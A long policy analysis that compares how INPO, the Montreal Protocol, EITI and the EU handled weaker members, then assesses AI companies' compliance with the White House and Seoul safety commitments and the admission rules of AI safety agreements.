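In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), each utility had until then behaved like an "island unto itself", and they united partly because the unsafe ones threatened all the others. An entry test would have excluded the utilities that most needed to change.

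The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site, and up to two more on the report. If a plant did badly, INPO checked on it more often and arranged for other plants to help.

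INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met alone with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and didn't mention the rest. About 40 percent of the sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4.

The public never saw these grades. INPO officials argued that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Outsiders couldn't judge a utility by its membership either, because every utility belonged. The pressure came from those who knew the grades and could act on them, including the utilities' own mutual insurer, which charged lower premiums for sites with top grades.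 No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have lost its cover.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. NRC inspectors could read INPO's reports but did not keep copies. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC also decided against issuing a public safety notice about a dozen times in two years because INPO had already warned the industry in private.

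### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO's hardest case was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric operated and co-owned with other utilities. INPO told the company in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and a year later it graded the plant 5. It raised the grade to 4 in late 1986. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Witnesses also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room. INPO returned the grade to 5 that September.

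The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a different account in a letter that a Philadelphia Electric executive forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). Pate wrote that the company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. When the engineers complained to its managers and nothing changed, they reported the operators to the NRC. Pate had good reason to play up INPO's part but credited the engineers instead, so his version is probably right. It also fits *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello 1988), in which the NRC's executive director wrote that the agency acted after confirming the information in its own investigation.

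The plant therefore ran for more than a year after its first rating of 5, even though INPO had visited it repeatedly and warned the chief executive in person. INPO had much more influence once the plant was closed and needed the NRC's permission to restart. It attacked the company's recovery plan, briefed the board of directors, and asked the company to share INPO's findings with the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. By the NRC's account, the company produced a full response only in April 1988, after "considerable prodding". Several of its top executives lost their jobs, and other utilities learned to take INPO seriously.

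American nuclear plants did improve. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. By 1995, the median plant reached 82.6 percent on a similar measure, and emergency shutdowns had fallen by almost 90 percent since 1980, according to the industry's own figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996).

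INPO's share of the credit is uncertain because every utility joined, leaving no outsiders to compare with members. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits a strong regulator as well as INPO for later gains. *Why is INPO far more effective*, a blog post by Devanney, an admirer of INPO, attributes much of the 1980s rise in output to growing demand for electricity. Demand doesn't explain the drop in emergency shutdowns nearly as well, so that drop is better evidence of INPO's effect. But the NRC was also changing its approach after Three Mile Island, and Peach Bottom suggests that INPO needed the NRC.

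Most utilities at the time had a local monopoly, so they could help a weak plant without helping a competitor. The National Commission warned that an INPO for oil companies would be harder to build, because oil companies use more varied technology, guard their secrets from one another, and worry about antitrust law. AI developers resemble oil companies in all three ways. Money would be less of a problem, since INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

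### Extra time and money under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries a ten-year grace period. To qualify, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main chemicals, CFCs and halons, as the NDC Partnership's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* explains. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996. Developing countries that qualified had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

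A developing country that was still using CFCs in 1995 was therefore complying with the treaty. Because the treaty set the deadlines in advance, nobody had to decide each year whether to excuse the country.

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade bans. From 1990, members could not import ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. A country without its own factories would eventually have had trouble finding a supplier. But the bans did not bring in every country. China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay for developing countries' switch to other chemicals.

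The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that countries pledged $5.1 billion to the fund between 1991 and 2025, of which the fund approved $4.5 billion in spending and paid out $3.9 billion. It also reports that developing countries eliminated about 510,000 tonnes of chemical use and production, weighted by how much damage each chemical does. That is very roughly $7,600 a tonne, although some of the money went to other work. Countries that used large amounts received about $3.7 billion and those that used little received about $350 million, so most of the money went where the potential harm was greatest.

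According to the Multilateral Fund, developing countries have completely phased out CFCs, halons and three other ozone-destroying chemicals, and should phase out HCFCs, the less harmful replacements for CFCs, by 2030. However, each country reported its own figures, and scientists outside the treaty's reporting system discovered at least one large violation that had gone unreported. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues found from atmospheric measurements that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although production should have been close to zero. Other scientists traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Under a draft decision from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, the fund would consider the cost of new monitoring stations when it draws up plans for pilot projects.

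Members treated open failure more gently than cheating. Russia, which did not count as a developing country, admitted in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports and made financial help depend on better reporting. Russian production ended in 2000. This roughly fits the capacity explanation, but Russia also risked losing both the money and its trade.

The treaty succeeded partly through luck with technology. By the time developing countries had to act, rich countries had already paid to develop substitutes, and any manufacturer that wanted to sell refrigerators in those countries had to switch anyway. A grace period works well when waiting makes compliance cheaper, which may not happen for AI developers. Testing tools will probably get cheaper, but more capable models also need more tests, so an entrant given a two-year extension could be further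 from meeting the standard when it ends.

### Candidates for transparency

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) comes closest to what an AI agreement with provisional membership might look like. Its members are governments. To join, a country had to set up a committee of officials, companies and civic groups, and write a work plan. It then became a candidate and had two years to pass an outside assessment called validation. The World Bank published a guide to forming the committee, finding funding and producing a report.

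Twenty-two countries became candidates for the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in 2008. By their deadline in March 2010, only Azerbaijan and Liberia had passed its assessment, and nearly all the others asked for more time. According to Global Issues' *Self-Policing of Extractive Industries a 'Dismal' Failure* (2010), a Human Rights Watch director called the results "dismal" and complained that governments could easily sign up and claim to be open. EITI pointed out that the number of countries with a published report had almost doubled to 21 in the six months before the deadline.

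Both sides had a point, since the deadline got governments to act but most of them missed it. *Does transparency matter* (Sovacool and Andrews, 2015) reports that by February 2015, 32 of the 48 participating countries were compliant and 16 were candidates.

In 2016, EITI replaced its two labels with a grade for each requirement and an overall grade, ranging from "no progress" to "outstanding progress". Of the first 42 countries it assessed this way, four made satisfactory progress, 32 made "meaningful" progress, and EITI suspended the other six. The year before, two-thirds of members had been rated compliant. The results were lower because the new standard was more demanding and the old label had hidden many gaps, not because the countries had suddenly become worse. Some countries even fell short on the committee and the work plan, which they were supposed to have before they joined.

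The more detailed grades showed countries what to fix. The first ten countries to be assessed a second time had fully corrected 80 of their combined 100 problems. That is a good record, but the group is small and some countries slipped back. Grading paperwork also had limits. In an early batch of 13 assessments, seven countries fell short on their work plans, and several of the plans had vague objectives or none. EITI concluded that focusing too much on compliance often obscured the larger purpose. EITI's *Validation* explains that the organization changed the model again in 2021, to take more account of national priorities, and in 2025, to better capture progress and impact. Each country now gets a score out of 100, and a poor score can lead to suspension.

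EITI's *Countries* now lists 55 participating countries, six of them suspended. Eleven have a grade of "high" or better, and 17 have "fairly low" or "low". The Netherlands is among the 17 with low grades, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea are among the eleven with high ones, so a lack of money can't explain every low grade. Eight other countries have left or lost their place. Azerbaijan, one of the first two to pass, withdrew in 2017 after EITI suspended it over its treatment of civic groups. If EITI had stopped checking countries after promoting them, it would still list Azerbaijan as compliant.

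The effect on corruption is much less encouraging. *Extractive Industries and Corruption* found that poor countries and those with a reputation for corruption were more likely to join, and that membership had not improved their corruption scores. The scores may be a bad test, because they record perceptions, and a government that publishes its accounts may expose corruption that people had not known about. U4's *Has the EITI been successful?* describes a review of 50 evaluations, which concluded that EITI had spread the idea of transparency and made it routine, but that nobody had shown how this leads to development. Rustad et al. (2016), in *Has the extractive industries transparency initiative been a success?*, likewise found that EITI had been most successful at meeting its own institutional goals. 3ie, an organisation that assesses evidence on development, has low confidence in the 2016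 review because it mainly counted results for and against. 3ie (2020) adds that rigorous studies are scarce, partly because researchers struggle to find comparable countries outside EITI.

### The European Union before and after the reward

In 1993, the EU told the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe that they could join once they had stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to carry out EU law. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, explain the results as a bargain in which a government adopts an EU rule if the reward outweighs the political disadvantages at home. The reward counts for more if it is large and will come soon, and if the government believes it will get the reward if, and only if, it complies. They found that countries adopted EU rules patchily before the EU made them a condition of membership,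 and much more widely afterwards.

The EU showed that it was willing to withhold membership when it left Slovakia out of the first round of talks in 1997 because the Slovak government was undermining democracy. That government did not reform, since it might have lost power if politics were free. Voters removed it in 1998, and Slovakia joined with nine other countries in 2004.

Many of these countries might have reformed anyway because their leaders wanted to be like western Europe. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley 2004) tries to address this problem by tracing individual decisions about ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania. European organisations sometimes only argued for a change, and sometimes made membership depend on it. Argument alone rarely worked, and when it did, opposition at home was usually weak and the change modest. Membership conditions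 worked surprisingly well even against strong opposition. These results matter for the claim that an AI developer will absorb better habits from other members, because a developer whose investors want a fast release is in much the same position as a government facing strong opposition at home. However, the governments Kelley studied had not yet joined, so they had not had the chance to learn as members.

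Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 although they still had to reform their courts and fight corruption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reported on their progress under a special arrangement that was supposed to be temporary but lasted until 2023. For three years, the EU could also have refused to recognise some of the two countries' court rulings, but it never did. Other members instead withheld full membership of Europe's passport-free travel area until 2025.

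The countries that joined the EU in 2004 seemed at first to show that a body can safely ease pressure on new members after admitting them. *After Conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2008) found that nearly all of the new members complied better with EU law in their first four years than nearly all of the old ones. *Why No Backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) found that democratic reform had slowed after accession but had not generally reversed.

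The governments elected in Hungary in 2010 and Poland in 2015 then brought courts and public media under closer political control. By 2019, Hungary had become the first EU member that the monitoring group Freedom House rated only "partly free". A study that stopped four or five years after admission would have missed these changes.

Compliance with EU law probably held up better than democracy because the EU kept enforcing the law. The Commission can take a member to the EU's court, which can impose fines. The EU cannot expel a member for becoming less democratic. It can suspend a member's vote, but only if all the other governments first agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached EU values. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other from this. Withholding money proved more practical, and in December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary.

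Other causes could explain the backsliding too. The financial crisis discredited established parties in much of Europe, and Turkey became less democratic while it was still waiting to join. Admission may only have removed a restraint. Hungary might have backslid further if it had stayed outside the EU, where nobody could have frozen its funds.

### What a laggard stood to lose

| Body | Terms for weaker members | Who checked | What a laggard could lose | Result |
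|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Full membership at once | Inspectors and staff from other utilities | Insurance and, through the NRC, permission to operate | Almost 90 percent fewer emergency shutdowns by 1995 |
| Montreal Protocol | Ten extra years | The countries themselves, then outside scientists | Funding and trade | CFCs phased out, with one large known violation |
| EITI | Two years as a candidate | Outside assessors | Its status | More reports, no clear effect on corruption |
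| EU, before accession | No membership until they reformed | European Commission | Membership | Widespread reform |
| EU, after accession | Full membership | European Commission and EU court | Some funding | EU law mostly kept, democracy weaker in two countries |

The members that changed most had something valuable to lose for as long as they were below the standard. The repeated game described earlier predicts this. The EU is the best evidence because the same countries were observed both with and without something valuable to lose. Responsible Care also fits, since its association never expelled a member for failing to comply.

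But the bodies also differed in how easily their results could be measured. Reactor shutdowns and tonnes of CFCs are easier to count than corruption or the independence of courts, so INPO and the Montreal Protocol could hardly have hidden a complete failure, and their members knew what they had to do. Historians also write more about bodies that became famous, and others with strict penalties may have collapsed early and left few records.

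AI companies would struggle to impose the strongest of these penalties on their own. INPO relied on an insurer and a regulator, and the Montreal Protocol relied on governments that controlled their borders. AI companies would probably need governments or large customers to make benefits such as public contracts depend on membership.

The cases offer only a little evidence about whether existing members slacken when weaker ones join. INPO had no existing members when the weak utilities joined. Rich countries tightened their own ozone targets in 1990, at the same meeting where they agreed to pay for developing countries, so helping weaker members didn't stop them from doing more. But they were also reacting to alarming measurements of the ozone layer and to better substitutes, and might have gone as far without the newcomers.

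Two weak members can also protect each other from punishment, as the case of Hungary and Poland suggests. Gradual admission with a two-thirds vote on the standard, as in the model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, would not prevent this if sanctions require unanimity. An AI body that admits developers early should bar any member under review from voting on another member's suspension.

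## Audits of AI companies that signed safety commitments early

Nobody inspects AI developers the way INPO inspects nuclear plants, so outsiders judge them mostly by what they publish. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 are the two sets old enough to judge this way. Neither required companies to meet the standard before signing, so both are large-scale examples of early admission.

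### The White House signatories, wave by wave

Wang and colleagues scored companies on 30 practices drawn from the eight White House commitments, counting only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The practices included internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff attack a model to find its weaknesses, and paying outsiders who report flaws. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and practice. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

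Companies signed in three waves. The averages in this table come from the paper's scores for individual practices.

| Wave | Companies | All 30 practices | Without the 4 watermarking practices | Only the 7 public-reporting practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 64.3% | 75.5% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 36.5% | 60.7% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| All | 16 | 53.3% | 47.4% | 64.3% |

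The first seven companies average 69.0 percent. Adding the eight from September 2023 lowers the average to 56.0 percent, and adding Apple lowers it to 53.3. The later companies' lower scores account for the whole drop, so it isn't evidence that any of the first seven reduced their efforts. The scores don't show that the first seven kept up their efforts either, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

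The watermarking practices, which cover ways of marking images and sound made by AI, raise most of the scores. Fourteen companies got full marks for them, many because they made no images or sound to mark. Leaving these practices out lowers the average scores of both large waves and slightly widens the gap between them.

The text of the paper gives lower averages than the table above, 42.5 percent for the second wave and 52.3 percent overall. The difference seems to come mainly from outdated scores for Palantir and Scale AI. The text gives both companies 36.7 percent, but the paper's practice-by-practice results add up to 46.7 percent for Palantir and 40 percent for Scale AI. Adobe's 36.7 percent is correct, since the detailed results credit it with 11 of the 30 practices.

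### Signing late or being a different kind of company

The second wave signed only two months after the first and had 15 months before the audit's cut-off date, so lack of time can hardly explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first seven companies were already doing. Apple had only five months, which may explain part of its low score.

Six of the seven first-wave signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which has an entry test. Those six averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the ten companies outside the Forum. Inflection, the only first-wave signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7 percent, below the second-wave average.

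So only one company, Inflection, can help separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being the kind of company that joins the Forum, and its score resembled those of companies that signed late. Inflection is also a poor test, because Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off date. The audit can show only that the signatories that scored well were a particular group of companies, nearly all of which signed first.

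The scoring slightly favoured Forum members. One of the 30 practices was belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most of the companies credited with it qualified through Forum membership. Without this practice, the gap between Forum members and the other companies shrinks only from 34 points to 32.

Even within the Forum, the early members scored higher. Its four founders averaged 78.3 percent, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each scored 66.7 percent. As with ISO 14001, the companies that joined first were probably already the most committed.

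Lack of money explains little of the difference in scores. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, scored lowest, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which were much younger than most of the others, scored highest. The three start-ups in the second wave, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI, averaged 40 percent, compared with 47 percent for the five larger companies that signed with them. With only eight companies, that difference could easily be chance.

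When the second wave of companies signed in September 2023, the White House also changed which models the commitments covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company that stayed a year behind the leaders could have signed without ever building a model the commitments covered.

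In this case, weaker companies joined under stricter wording, the opposite of what opponents of early admission fear. However, the government, not the members, made this change.

### Silence and non-compliance

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on any of the other seven may just not have disclosed what it did.

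On the seven public-reporting practices, where a company breaks its commitment by publishing nothing, the first wave scored 15 points higher than the second. On the other 23 practices, it scored 27 points higher. The second wave may therefore have scored low partly because its companies said little about what they do, though the first wave may also have followed more of the practices that companies don't have to report.

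Four of the seven first-wave companies and four of the eight second-wave companies showed that outsiders had red-teamed their models. Six first-wave companies showed that their own staff had done so, compared with only one in the second wave. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI had public proof of outside red-teaming but none of internal red-teaming. It would be strange for all three to invite outsiders to attack their models without ever trying it themselves, so at least some of their zeros for internal red-teaming are probably wrong.

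Other parts of the scoring were generous. Wang and colleagues credited a company for taking a step towards keeping a promise, even if the company also did something that worked against that promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platform makes child abuse harder to detect.

Companies judged themselves even more generously. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments because it had published material about its models that anyone could read. Salesforce cited its payments to people who report security flaws, but didn't say whether these covered its AI systems. Both companies would presumably have passed under a safety agreement that let members grade themselves, as Responsible Care did in the 1990s.

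Protecting model weights was the weakest area. In the detailed results, ten companies showed no proof of any of the three practices. (The count in the paper's text is eleven because it includes Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed results.) The ten include Apple, IBM and Nvidia, which could afford good security. They may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves, but each of the three practices was described publicly by at least one company.

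All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only five, all from the first wave of signatories, published safety evaluations. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, similarly reduced accidents but not pollution. This pattern suggests that an AI body should first check the practices that don't help a new member's business.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report within, for example, six months of signing on what they have done about each promise and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its promises to its actions. A body that admits developers early could ask for such a report when they join and again at the deadline, and could accept sensitive details in confidence.

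### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a particular document, a safety framework focused on severe risks, by the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK government added the four later signatories to its page for the commitments on February 7, 2025, days before the summit, so some of them may have had little time to prepare one.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of what the signatories have published.

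| Signatories | Framework | Partial document | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sixteen | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| Four that joined later | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarized how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If these documents count, the compliance rate for all twenty companies rises from 60 to 70 percent.

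The deadline seems to have worked for a while. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven, with Nvidia's still missing and xAI's marked as a draft. METR (2025) counted twelve in March 2025, a few weeks after the summit. Some of the twelve may have missed the deadline by days or weeks.

In December 2025, METR still counted the same twelve companies. None of the eight remaining signatories had published a full framework in the previous nine months, although METR was naming them publicly. Z.ai and Mistral still had none in June 2026.

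Most of EITI's first candidates also missed their deadline, but many later passed. EITI could suspend a candidate that fell behind, whereas a company that broke its Seoul promise remained a signatory. The repeated game would predict this pattern for a developer that gets its benefits when it signs and risks little afterwards. The pattern could also mean that every company willing to write a framework had done so by March 2025, and that no penalty the other signatories could impose would have persuaded the rest to write one.

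Members of the Frontier Model Forum were again more likely to comply. All six companies that belonged to it at the end of 2024 published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories published one, but location alone doesn't explain the results. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in the United Arab Emirates, and only G42 published a framework.

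The Seoul commitments can have led to at most nine of the original signatories' ten frameworks, and at most two from the four companies that joined later. They can't have caused Anthropic's, because it published the first version in September 2023, eight months before it signed. The true total is probably lower, since METR notes that several companies had begun to publish such policies voluntarily before Seoul.

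Laws now require much of what companies promised at Seoul. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers of frontier AI to write, follow and publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Future auditors will therefore struggle to tell whether a company is keeping its Seoul promise or obeying the law, as happened when regulation began to require what Responsible Care members had promised.

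European rules may also hide some compliance from the public. Mistral and IBM have signed the EU's code of practice, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* explains that the code's safety rules call for a framework covering four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model they release. A signatory could therefore have given European officials documents it never published. This would make the public safer if the officials read them carefully, but it wouldn't fulfil the Seoul promise to publish.

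Meta, by contrast, published a framework as it had promised at Seoul but refused to sign the European code. Whether a developer has signed one agreement is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will sign or comply with another.

### How good the published frameworks are

METR's December 2025 comparison lists nine elements that a framework can contain, such as the capability levels that would trigger stronger safeguards and the conditions under which a company would stop developing a model. On average, the twelve frameworks contain 82 percent of these elements. If the eight companies without a full framework count as having none, the average for all twenty signatories is 49 percent.

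Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements, Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. Cohere's framework counts the same as Anthropic's in a yes-or-no tally, even though the Seoul promise was about severe risks and Cohere's framework addresses harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes.

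METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed how good twelve of the frameworks were and gave them far lower scores, with a median of about 18 percent. It found the commitments so vague that outsiders often couldn't predict what a company would decide, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. This is a serious problem for any body that wants to punish broken promises, because a member can always claim that its promise allowed what it did.

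The paper also found that a company could score 54 percent by adopting the best practice that any of its peers already used for each item. The typical framework scores a third of that, even though the frameworks are public and a company could copy good ideas without joining anything. This gap is useful evidence on whether entrants learn from stronger members. A lack of good examples was evidently not what held these companies back, though most of the twelve frameworks appeared within a few months of one another, which left little time for copying, and some of the practices are expensive to carry out.

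By June 2026, the best frameworks had improved somewhat, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even these still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives want. xAI does not tie its release decisions to whether a model has crossed a threshold.

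### Companies that never signed

The institute's index is one of the few sources that list signatories and non-signatories together. The table shows only its grades for safety frameworks.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
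| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Five of the seven signatories published a framework, and neither of the non-signatories did. This could be because signing helps, or because companies that already wanted a framework were more willing to sign. Among the four companies without a framework, these grades show no more effect of signing than the overall scores do.

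The grades also show that publishing a framework can do little for safety. xAI has one and received a D, barely above the D− of two companies that have none. The institute explains that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, not their own efforts. A signatory with a poor framework may therefore be hardly safer than an outsider that obeys strict laws.

Z.ai does some things that companies normally promise in a safety framework. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety evaluation and published the model's scores on two tests of cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Z.ai has no framework, so nobody outside the company knows what result would have made it withhold the weights permanently, or whether it will delay the next model.

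DeepSeek isn't quite an outsider in this comparison, because Chinese companies made their own safety commitments in December 2024. METR's earlier list describes those commitments as mirroring the ones made at Seoul, and links to an article from the Carnegie think tank whose title names DeepSeek among the firms "converging" with Western companies. Comparing DeepSeek with the Seoul signatories therefore partly compares one set of promises with another. If both sets work equally well, or equally badly, the comparison will show no effect from signing at Seoul.

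Shanghai AI Laboratory is a better outside comparison, because it didn't sign at Seoul but has written its own framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports the laboratory's tests of frontier risks under that framework, and had reached version 1.5 by February 2026. On paper, the laboratory has done more than the eight signatories that never published a full framework. It is a research institute and probably faces less commercial pressure than they do, but its example shows that a developer can adopt the practice without signing, so a body that takes credit for every framework its members publish will overstate its influence.

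Five of the seven signatories in the index returned the institute's questionnaire, and neither of the non-signatories did. xAI had answered in every earlier edition but didn't this time. Mistral never replied, although the institute's president told AFP that the institute had "reached out many, many times" (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

Mistral told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit how it develops models, which anyone can download and change. This objection has some merit, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and others can remove its safeguards. But the same facts make testing before release more important. Meta has also released downloadable models and still published a safety framework. If Mistral thought that the Seoul standard didn't suit open models, it could have said so before signing, and a body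 with provisional membership could have agreed on different terms with it.

### When a leading member weakens its own promise

The evidence so far is about entrants and weak members, but critics of early admission also worry that strong members will loosen their commitments. Anthropic, one of the strongest, did so in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

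The company that weakened its promise had the best framework in the index and still does. A compliance rate based on whether a framework exists would not have changed. METR's December 2025 comparison credits Anthropic with conditions for halting development, but it describes version 2.2 of the framework and was out of date two months later. METR's *Published company policies* shows three further revisions by the end of May 2026. A body that lets members write their own frameworks needs to keep the old versions and compare them with the new ones, because a member can revise its framework to promise less without violating it.

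The timing gives little reason to think Anthropic dropped the pledge in reaction to weak entrants. The four later signatories had joined by February 2025. Anthropic updated its framework in March and again in May that year, and METR still found conditions for halting development in the May version. Anthropic dropped the pledge about a year after the last of the four joined. None of them is an obvious rival for the lead, and Anthropic's closest competitors, such as OpenAI and Google, had signed on the same day as Anthropic.

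Rivalry is a more likely cause, since some of the weakened pledges include conditions about competitors. 민 (2026) reports in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, published in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, that the institute also fears the leaders' retreat will pressure other companies to lower their standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

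The institute's overall grades fell for some companies in both groups. Of the six Seoul signatories that it graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai fell, Meta rose, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind stayed the same. Of the two non-signatories, DeepSeek fell and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same. But the institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, so a lower grade doesn't always mean a company's behaviour got worse.

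Early admission could weaken a pledge like Anthropic's new one, even if every entrant complied. A company that promises to pause only while it is well ahead no longer has to pause once a rival gets close, and sharing technical knowledge with entrants could help them catch up. Similarly, in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader takes fewer safety precautions when its lead is smaller.

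Leading companies have also made other promises depend on their rivals. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but none of them offered to go first. According to the institute, all three assume that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would stop at the same time under identical terms that others could verify.

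Under terms like these, a single important developer that refuses to join can release all the others from their promises, much as one player's low choice limits everyone in the minimum-effort game. This is a good reason to bring in a developer such as Z.ai or DeepSeek before it meets the standard. But signing wouldn't satisfy the condition unless the entrant also let someone check its conduct, because the other companies want proof that their rivals have stopped.

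## Admission rules in AI safety agreements

AI safety agreements differ in whether developers that join must let anyone check their conduct. Among the main agreements in force or planned in December 2026, only the Frontier Model Forum requires developers to prove their safety practices before joining, and only the European Union's code of practice is backed by law. Most of the others let a company sign before proving its safety practices and don't specify who will check whether it complied.

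### Proof before entry at the Frontier Model Forum

To join the Frontier Model Forum, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models endanger public safety and society, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks, and show that it supports safety research, including outside evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

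An applicant's safety reviews must cover a model's whole lifecycle, and the applicant must show that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". That wording is easy to satisfy. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, but its policy would probably still pass because a review could delay a release in some circumstances.

The Forum's published membership criteria include no review after a member joins and no procedure for removing one, although the Forum may have such rules in unpublished documents.

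At the end of 2024, the Forum had six members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined later as applicants. It is hard to judge from two successful applications how strictly the Forum applies its test.

Z.ai would probably meet the capability standard but fail the safety standard unless it published a framework. A small company with careful practices and unremarkable models would fail the capability standard. That makes sense for a body focused on frontier risks, but it means that failing to qualify is not always a sign of poor safety.

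### Signing first under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no entry test, so any company that provides such a model can sign before anyone has examined its practices. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for the most powerful models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it obeys the EU's rules on transparency and copyright.

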